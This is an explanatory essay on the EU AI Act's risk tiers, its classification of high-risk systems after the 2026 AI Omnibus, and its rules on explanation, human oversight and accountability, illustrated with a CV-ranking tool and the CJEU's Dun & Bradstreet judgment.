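# The EU AI Act's Risk-Based Rules and the Principles of Explainability, Accountability and Human Oversight

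## The AI Act's risk tiers and the ethical principles behind them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It also applies to firms outside the EU that sell AI systems there or whose systems produce output for use there, as the law firm Cooley notes. The EU chose binding rules, while other governments had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*.

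The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. One reason for the law, according to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. That makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring or in an application for public benefits. The ethical principles of explainability, accountability and human oversight address this problem. The Act applies them unevenly, because the duties that apply to a system depend on its risk class, and most systems fall into a class with hardly any duties.

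### Risk tiers and roles

The scheme has four tiers, and what mainly decides the tier is the use of a system, not the technique inside it.

The top tier consists of prohibited practices, of which the Commission counts nine. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them worse because of the score. The ninth prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

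High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters, are lawful, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk either because of its role in a regulated product, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and credit scoring. The company that provides such a system must meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Before the system goes on the market, the company must also show through a conformity assessment that it has met them.

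Some systems are subject only to the disclosure duties in Article 50. A customer-service chatbot must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. These duties apply in addition to any others, so a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk system, must also disclose that it is a machine.

The Act leaves all other AI systems, such as spam filters, largely unregulated. Only a general duty to support AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they work with, applies to organisations in every tier.

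Large language models fit this scheme poorly because a model that can perform hundreds of tasks has no single use to classify. During the negotiations, the Council and the Parliament, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Companies developing the most advanced models must notify the Commission and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are harms that could spread widely through the economy or society. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A CV-sorting tool that runs on someone else's language model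 is still an AI system with its own risk class, whatever rules apply to the model.

Most duties under the Act fall on two parties, the provider and the deployer. Article 3 defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain built the tool for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

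The job applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. Article 3 does not define this term. Affected persons have no duties under the Act and few rights. The most important right here is to an explanation of certain decisions. They also have no say in the system's intended purpose, which largely determines its risk class. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

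### The timetable after the AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI or AI Omnibus, postponed them. It was signed on 8 July 2026, the date in its title, though some accounts date its adoption to 29 June, when the Council took its decision. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to its preamble, the rules were postponed because the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules were not in place on time.

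| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and new generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
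| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission had proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on its own finding that standards and other tools were ready. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and insisted on fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can now plan for known dates, but the duties will begin then even if the standards are late again.

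A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model of AI system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules until it changes the design significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A private employer could therefore still be ranking applicants in 2031 with a tool from 2027 that is exempt from all the high-risk duties on explanation and oversight.

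### From the 2019 Guidelines to binding articles

The principles are older than the Act. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the Commission had appointed, presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A draft from the previous December had drawn more than 500 comments. Trustworthy AI, on the Group's account, is lawful, ethical and robust, and it meets seven requirements:

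- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety, accuracy included
- privacy and sound handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, which covers diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability

The list includes explainability under transparency, which also covers traceability (being able to reconstruct how a result came about) and telling people they are dealing with an AI system. The Group wanted explanations adapted to whoever receives them.

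The Guidelines describe three arrangements for human oversight, which differ in strength. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in each decision. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system and can step in. A "human in command" decides whether and when to use the system. Accountability in the Guidelines includes responsibility for a system's outcomes, auditability and accessible redress for people the system harms.

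The Guidelines had no legal force. After a pilot phase, the Group turned them into a self-assessment checklist, published in July 2020, which companies were free to ignore. The Act refers to the Guidelines in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Under Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account.

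Recital 27 repeats the Group's seven requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles", which developers should build into AI models "when possible". The Act keeps the word "requirements" for its own binding rules. The recital explains six of the seven principles but only lists the seventh, accountability.

The binding duties are in the articles. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, judge the duties for high-risk systems to be closely aligned with the Group's requirements. For the three principles that matter here, the main connections are these:

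| Principle | Article | What the article requires for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 13 | Providers make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions |
| | 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to affected persons on request |
| Human oversight | 14 | Providers design the system so that people can oversee it |
| | 26 | Deployers assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it |
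| Accountability | 9 | Providers identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| | 11 | Providers draw up technical documentation |
| | 12 | The system can record events automatically in logs |
| | 17 | Providers run a quality management system |
| | 27 | Certain deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights before use |

Of the principles, accountability matches the Act's articles least closely. The five articles listed beside it require records, procedures and assessments, which an investigator would need to establish what went wrong. None of them entitles an injured person to redress, although the Expert Group included redress in the principle.

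### What the principles mean

Article 3 defines 70 terms, including "risk" and "performance of an AI system", but not explainability, transparency, interpretability, accountability or human oversight. People often use the first three interchangeably, so a single example will help define them. Suppose the supermarket chain's software gives an applicant 41 points out of 100, and the chain rejects her.

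Transparency is the broadest of the terms and concerns what people who deal with a system are told about it. The chain is transparent if it tells applicants that software ranks them, and the provider is transparent if it tells the chain how often the rankings are wrong, but neither fact explains the 41 points.

Interpretability is a property of the model itself, meaning that a person can read the model's structure and follow it from input to output. If the software is a ten-line scorecard, a recruiter can add up the points by hand. Even the engineers who trained a neural network with millions of parameters cannot follow it this way.

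Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable and true reasons for an output. The applicant, for example, might learn that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score by 15 points. An interpretable model makes such reasons easy to find. For an opaque model, separate software can estimate them afterwards, but the estimate may be wrong. So a system can be explainable to some extent without being interpretable.

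Human oversight means that people can understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop a system. In this case, a recruiter has oversight if they can see that the gap was parental leave and put the applicant back on the shortlist. Even a readable scorecard provides no oversight if the chain sends rejections automatically and nobody looks at them.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must justify a decision and, if it was wrong, face consequences or provide redress. It can be missing even when the applicant has a clear explanation and a recruiter had every chance to intervene. This happens if the chain blames the software house, the software house blames the chain's settings, and neither has to reopen her application.

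### A yes-or-no class and principles of degree

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Both vary continuously, but a system is classified as either high-risk or not. The provider must make this classification before anyone uses the system, based mostly on what the system is for.

The principles have no such threshold. An explanation of a score of 41 can take one sentence or forty pages, and how much detail is enough depends on who is asking and why. The applicant wants to know what she could dispute or do differently. The recruiter wants to know whether to trust this score. An engineer at the software house is looking for faults across thousands of scores, and a supervisory authority may be looking for discrimination. An explanation that helps one of them can be useless to the others. Oversight also varies, from a glance at a ranked list to a full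 second reading of every CV.

The Act handles the mismatch by using a system's risk class to determine whether the duties apply and flexible wording to define their extent. Under Article 14, for example, oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. There is a good case for this design, because a threshold lets companies know in advance which rules apply to them, and a flexible standard avoids imposing the same oversight on exam-marking software and a surgical robot. But providers still have to work out how much explanation and oversight their own systems need, which the risk class does not specify, and they face three conflicts in doing so.

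Explanation and oversight can reduce performance. If the model that ranks applicants best is one that nobody can interpret, replacing it with the ten-line scorecard makes the rankings worse. A recruiter who overrides sound rankings also makes them worse. Accuracy is an ethical and legal concern as well as a commercial one, because it is part of the Expert Group's requirement of technical robustness and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of it. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a European think tank, examines Articles 13 and 15 together and weighs ways of implementing them given the trade-offs. Whether performance falls, and by how much, is an empirical question whose answer varies by system.

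The principles also conflict with one another. To check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the software house may need data on applicants' ethnicity. Collecting the data would help make the tool fairer but would intrude on applicants' privacy. The lawmakers themselves set the terms for this trade-off in Article 4a, which the AI Omnibus inserted. It permits such processing only where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

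The Act has no comparable rule for cases where explainability, oversight and accountability conflict. For example, a fluent explanation may make a recruiter less likely to question a bad score. The more freely recruiters depart from the tool's rankings, the harder it is to establish afterwards whether the tool or the recruiter was responsible for a rejection.

Finally, a company can meet a requirement without achieving its aim. Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, but it then lists abilities the overseer must have: to interpret the output, to override it, and to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it). A recruiter may have all of these abilities, along with a warning on the screen, and still approve every ranking without reading it.

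Lawmakers have shifted the AI literacy duty in Article 4 from results towards effort. Until July 2026, the article required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the AI Omnibus, they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but are explicitly not required to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company can now comply by giving its staff suitable training, even if some of them still do not understand the tool afterwards.

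## How a risk class decides which systems must be explained and overseen

Providers classify their own systems under Article 6. A system can be high-risk either because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk class under one of four exceptions. If the provider concludes that its system is not high-risk, the Act's articles on explanation and human oversight do not apply to the provider or the deployer.

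The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, is the fullest guide to these tests. According to the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But supervisory authorities will use them as a starting point, as Secure Privacy points out, so a provider that departs from them needs to record its reasons.

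### AI in regulated products

Under the product route in Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and gas appliances, so the class can include consumer goods as well as professional equipment.

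A component counts as a safety component if it has a safety function, such as triggering an emergency stop, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission illustrates this with household gas appliances. Software that makes combustion more efficient has no safety function, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that sets heating times according to the household's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would mean only discomfort or a higher bill.

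The European Union narrowed the definition in the AI Omnibus because the old wording could put more systems in the class than their risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1c) excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

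The change is limited, because under Article 6(1b) a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The combustion software therefore stays in the class and the heating scheduler stays out, as in the Commission's draft, which predates the amendment. Manufacturers mainly gain certainty that a convenience feature does not become a safety component just because it is part of a regulated product.

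The Omnibus moved the machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the Act's own articles on transparency and oversight do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can therefore be high-risk under Article 6 while its manufacturer's duties are in the machinery rules. For products still in Section A, the Commission can limit individual duties, including those on transparency and oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well.

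### Listed uses and the intended purpose

Most systems that judge people enter the high-risk class by the other route, Article 6(2) and Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. One listed use in employment is recruiting or selecting people, which includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements is also used in employment, but the European Commission places it outside the class because it does not select people. The Commission can add or remove uses by delegated act under conditions set in Article 7.

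The same technique can be high-risk or not, depending on its intended purpose. At a border gate, software that compares a traveller's face with the photo in their passport chip only verifies identity, which is not a listed high-risk use. If it also searches a criminal database for the face, it performs remote biometric identification, which is listed. Software that matches people to jobs is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to recommend vacancies to jobseekers, but not when jobseekers run it for themselves and only they see the results.

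The provider states the intended purpose, so it has an obvious reason to state it narrowly or vaguely. The European Commission wants to look at everything the provider publishes, including instructions, contracts and advertising. Suppose a company sells an office assistant based on a language model, and its terms of service exclude recruitment but its promotional video shows the assistant shortlisting applicants. Under the draft, the exclusion does not count, and the assistant is high-risk. Even without the video, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the material presents the assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

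This reading stretches the definition in Article 3, which separates reasonably foreseeable misuse from intended purpose. A company that has never mentioned recruitment could argue that it never stated such a purpose. But the Commission has a good practical reason for its position. If providers could avoid duties by leaving a purpose unstated, those with the vaguest marketing would have the fewest duties, and providers of the most versatile systems would benefit most. The Court may have to settle the question.

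A provider can keep an AI assistant out of the high-risk class by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its material and not promoting them. If a customer then uses the assistant to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the customer the provider of a high-risk system.

### Why a human in the process does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a system does not leave the high-risk class because it only advises and a person decides. A person's involvement does not change what the system is for, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by requiring it. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the classification. If a human signature were enough to take a system out of the class, Article 14 would no longer apply, and nobody would have to make sure that the person signing could understand or reject the output.

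Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough to meet one of them.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example that can qualify | Example that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the decision |
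| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Deriving criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) A preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

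All four conditions rest on the idea that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reads them narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider cannot take its system out of the high-risk class just by arguing that it is harmless, since the system must meet at least one of the conditions. A system that does so can leave the class even though the Commission concedes that certain risks might remain.

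Condition (c) allows the most influence, because the comparison may lead an official to reopen a finished decision, so it has its own safeguard, "proper human review". On the Commission's reading, the reviewer must consider the material behind the original decision as well as the system's result, and the system must give information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. A provider can therefore use this exception to avoid the Act's duties on explanation and oversight only if the system still offers some explanation and a human still oversees its use to some degree.

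A provider cannot avoid the class by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. If several modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, and exceptions that might cover a single module no longer apply. The Commission takes the same approach to AI agents that work through a series of linked steps.

### Profiling and the register

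None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve judgement or prediction about them. The European Commission explains that assessing the risk that a shipping container breaks import rules is not profiling, because it evaluates goods.

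A system can lose the exception by profiling people other than those the decision affects. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It might otherwise qualify under condition (c), but it loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A similar tool that analyses anonymised records of completed hiring rounds keeps the exception.

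The rule on profiling keeps systems with a listed use in the high-risk class, but it does not bring other systems in. For example, a streaming service that profiles its viewers to recommend films is not high-risk, because recommending films is not a listed use.

A provider that relies on an exception must record its reasoning before the system goes on the market. It has to describe the intended purpose, explain why the system would otherwise be high-risk, name the condition that applies, and show that the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this record at any time, and they can re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

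The provider must also register the exempted system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty in the Omnibus, but the lawmakers kept it, calling registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. However, they deleted two points from Annex VIII, so the entry no longer includes a short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states where the system is available. The entry still names the condition on which the provider relies. A rejected applicant or a journalist can therefore learn from the database that a provider claims its system performs a "narrow procedural task", but no longer why the provider thinks so.

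### A CV tool in two versions

The supermarket chain from the earlier example receives 300 applications for a branch manager job. Its software supplier offers a tool in two versions. The basic version reads each CV and enters the qualifications, employers and dates in a database that recruiters can search. The extended version also scores the applicants and shows recruiters the five with the highest scores.

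The basic version is almost identical to one of the European Commission's examples of an exempt system. The draft describes it as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. It is exempt under either. The extended version is high-risk because it appreciably influences recruiters' decisions, even though they can override its scores. It also profiles the applicants, which would by itself rule out an exception.

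Once the high-risk rules apply, the two versions carry these duties:

| | Extracts CV data | Ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for recruiters | No duty under the AI Act | The supplier makes the output interpretable and provides instructions (Article 13) |
| Explanation for applicants | No duty under the AI Act | The chain explains certain decisions on request (Article 86) |
| Human oversight | No duty under the AI Act | The supplier builds it in (Article 14), and the chain assigns competent people to it (Article 26) |
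| Proof of compliance | Written assessment and short registration | Technical documentation, conformity assessment and full registration |
| Data protection law | Applies | Applies |

The difference is large, and the boundary between the versions is less clear than the table suggests. Suppose a recruiter searches the basic version's database of 300 applicants for people with five years' experience and gets 40 names. The search has effectively filtered out the other 260. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission treats a tool as high-risk when it uses criteria entered by recruiters, such as years of experience, to produce a shortlist from online profiles and CV databases. A plain search of organised data can produce the same 40 names as an automatic shortlist. If the basic version also had a button that sorted the results by how well they fit the job description, it would clearly be high-risk,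 because assessing that fit is high-risk.

The basic version can also do harm. If it misreads a starting date of 2016 as 2026, an applicant with ten years' experience disappears from recruiters' search results and loses her chance at the job. Yet the AI Act gives her no right to an explanation and doesn't require anyone to check the extracted data.

### The objection from rights

This applicant has as much reason to want an explanation as someone the extended version ranked last. Her claim rests on having been turned down, and it is no weaker because this kind of software rarely does harm. If people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them, it is hard to see why they should lose that right because a software company decided, before it had heard of them, that its own product fell below a risk threshold.

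The draft draws an even sharper distinction in lending. Software that scores a person applying for a private loan is high-risk. But if a business owner's own creditworthiness backs a loan to her company, the European Commission puts the assessment outside the listed high-risk use, because the company is the main beneficiary. A bank might turn down both people based on the same facts about their personal finances.

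The objection also applies to the idea of risk itself. Combining the probability of harm with its severity is a method from product safety, and it works for products such as lift doors. Engineers can estimate how often the sensor will fail and how badly it might hurt someone, and society accepts the remaining risk in return for the convenience of lifts. This trade-off does not work for rights. An employer cannot justify one discriminatory rejection by pointing to a thousand fair ones, because the right not to suffer discrimination belongs to each applicant separately. There is also no agreed unit for the severity of an unexplained rejection, so multiplying it by a probability only appears precise.

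Defenders of the Act can reply that European law does weigh rights, though not in the way an engineer weighs hazards. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit most rights if it respects their essence and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The EU applied this test in the Omnibus when it justified the ban on non-consensual sexual images as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression. The Commission defends the high-risk class in similar terms, arguing that a closed list with exceptions keeps the duties targeted. Software that schedules job interviews, for example, is exempt. Requiring its provider to undergo a conformity assessment and its users to appoint trained overseers would cost a lot and protect hardly anyone. The Act does not allow balancing for some practices, such as social scoring, which it bans whatever safeguards a company offers.

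Proportionality is a convincing reason to reserve the duties that providers must meet in advance, such as documentation and built-in oversight, for uses where harm is more likely or more serious. These duties cost money for every system they cover, even if no one complains. Proportionality is a weaker reason to limit explanations on request, because an organisation has to give one only when someone asks, and that person may have suffered just as much from an exempt system. It can justify a shorter explanation in a minor case, but it does not obviously justify giving none.

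Data protection law covers part of the gap because it applies regardless of risk class. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from special rules such as the one on processing sensitive data to correct bias. The European Commission reminds companies that exempted systems may still be subject to the GDPR and, for platform workers, to the Platform Work Directive. The applicant can ask the chain what data it holds about her and have the wrong date corrected, whichever version of the tool it uses.

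This helps her only if she suspects a mistake and asks. The GDPR's duties also fall mainly on the chain, which decides how to use her data, while the supplier that designed the faulty software may have few duties. The GDPR has no equivalent to the requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act that a provider build oversight into its product, and its specific rights to an explanation and to human intervention cover only some automated decisions. The objection from rights is therefore strong against the AI Act alone but weaker against EU law as a whole.

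### The objection that the class is too wide

Raposo made the opposite criticism in September 2026, arguing that the high-risk class is too wide and its demands excessive. The European Commission's draft guidelines offer some support for this view. One of their examples of a high-risk system is an online platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with a task. The Commission treats such rankings as selection for employment purposes because they affect who gets work. By this logic, an app that ranks plumbers can need a conformity assessment and human oversight of its rankings.

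The closed list of exceptions adds to the problem. A system that has a listed use but poses little danger still counts as high-risk unless it meets one of the four conditions, and if it profiles people, it counts as high-risk even then. Lawmakers accepted parts of the criticism in the Omnibus. They acknowledged that compliance was a heavier burden than expected, and they narrowed the definition of a safety component because it risked covering too much. They made no comparable cut to the uses in Annex III, where most decisions about people fall.

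There is also a case for defining the class broadly. A low position on the platform can leave a self-employed plumber without work for a month, and the consumer who scrolls past his name has no idea that anything has gone wrong. Article 14 also lets oversight vary with risk and context, so the platform need not have a person approve every ranking. It might be enough for trained staff to monitor the rankings for unexplained drops and correct them. Even with light oversight, the platform would still have to meet the Act's fixed requirements, including documentation and conformity assessment.

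If the Commission removed such platforms from Annex III, they would avoid that expense, but the plumber would lose the protection of the Act's rules on explanation and oversight, because the expense and the protection depend on the same classification.

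## What explanations EU law requires

The AI Act requires different explanations for different audiences. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must document it for supervisory authorities and write instructions for deployers. After a decision, the deployer must explain it to the affected person on request. This last duty has no practical effect yet, so people who want to know why they were refused by software must rely on the GDPR. In a 2025 case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) clarified what explanation the GDPR entitles them to.

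### What authorities and deployers receive

Article 11 of the amended AI Act, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before its system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Authorities and the outside bodies that carry out some conformity assessments use this file to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. The provider must keep the file available for ten years. Small companies may use a simplified form, and the AI Omnibus extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Article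 11 does not entitle deployers or affected persons to see the file.

Under Article 13, deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with the help of the provider's instructions. The instructions cover the accuracy the provider measured in tests, known circumstances that could reduce it, and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. If the supplier of the CV-ranking tool knows that its rankings are less accurate for people who trained abroad, the supplier has to tell the supermarket chain.

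The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A supplier could argue that a model with no explanation feature complies as long as recruiters know how well a score of 41 predicts success in the job. The chain could reply that nobody can use a 41 appropriately without knowing what lowered it. The wording of Article 13 allows both readings.

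The chain may also have to give an applicant an explanation that its supplier had no clear duty to make possible. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, such as the deployer's duty to assign human oversight, but the duty to explain decisions to affected persons is in Article 86, in a different chapter. A careful buyer would close this gap in the contract, for instance by requiring the tool to report the main factors behind each score.

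### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Under Article 86, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must give the explanation, even if the provider understands the software far better. This makes sense for the rejected applicant, who knows which supermarket turned her down but probably not whose software it used.

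The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. If a hospital refuses someone an operation because of an AI medical device's output, the patient has this right only if the device's use is also on that list. The deployer must have based the decision on the system's output, and the decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because this condition depends on the person's own view, the deployer cannot refuse an explanation merely because it thinks the decision was harmless.

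Article 86 excludes one area of Annex III, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This is probably because such software mostly controls networks and is seldom used to assess people, and because detailed explanations could help an attacker. But if a utility follows a system's recommendation to cut off the heating in one block of flats during a shortage, the residents cannot use Article 86 to find out why the system recommended their building.

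EU or national law can also create exceptions to the right, and under Article 86(3) it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Deployers therefore do not have to explain the same decision twice under two laws. The legal scholar Tristan Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, thinks Article 86 adds fairly little to the GDPR. Almost every AI decision about a person involves personal data, so the GDPR already requires most of the explanation. On this view, Article 86 matters mainly for explaining the system's role in the procedure, including how several AI systems interact.

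Radtke probably underestimates how much it matters that Article 86, unlike the GDPR right, is not limited to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment extended that phrase to some preparatory scores. But if a recruiter reads an applicant's CV properly and rejects her partly because of her score, the GDPR right may not apply, while Article 86 can. The "main elements of the decision" should then include the recruiter's reasons as well as the reasons for the score. Many employers and banks keep a person in the process, so explaining such decisions could become Article 86's most important use.

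Enforcement of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is weaker than for most high-risk duties. Article 99(4) sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the duties it lists, which do not include Article 86. Member states must set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so the penalty for ignoring a request for an explanation will depend on national law. The AI Omnibus makes an exception for companies that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, supervises directly. The Office can fine these companies for breaching any applicable provision. They include a deployer in the same corporate group as the developer of both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, but not a supermarket that buys a tool from an unrelated supplier.

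### Whether Article 86 applies before December 2027

The high-risk rules that the AI Omnibus postponed are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under the amended Article 113 it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

An applicant who invoked the Article 86 right to an explanation today would still probably get no explanation. The right applies only to decisions involving high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed until 2 December 2027. Until then, no system is legally high-risk under Annex III, so the right covers no decisions.

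The applicant could object that Annex III already exists and that Article 86 refers to it directly. But the exceptions in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks, start only in December 2027, with the high-risk rules. Until then, her reading would extend the right to systems that those exceptions will later exclude, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion, because it exempts older, unchanged designs from the high-risk rules even after December 2027. The best reading is therefore that Article 86 has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, although no provision states this outright.

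The GDPR has applied throughout, but it may change too, because the Commission proposed amending it in the same package as the AI Omnibus. Those amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The refused phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. The CJEU largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

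An Austrian mobile operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified in the judgment only as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), according to which she was not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but D&B gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then refused to act because it thought the company had complied.

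CK sued again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to determine exactly what D&B owed her, and it appointed an expert. The expert proposed that D&B disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

D&B would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

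A check was justified because the information D&B had sent CK showed that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU in February 2022. The CJEU gave its judgment on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the ruling that CK was trying to enforce.

The CJEU started with the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful" or "relevant", and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the information's purpose, which is to help people subject to a solely automated decision exercise their rights to express a view on it and to contest it. They can hardly do so without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism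 worked and the result it produced.

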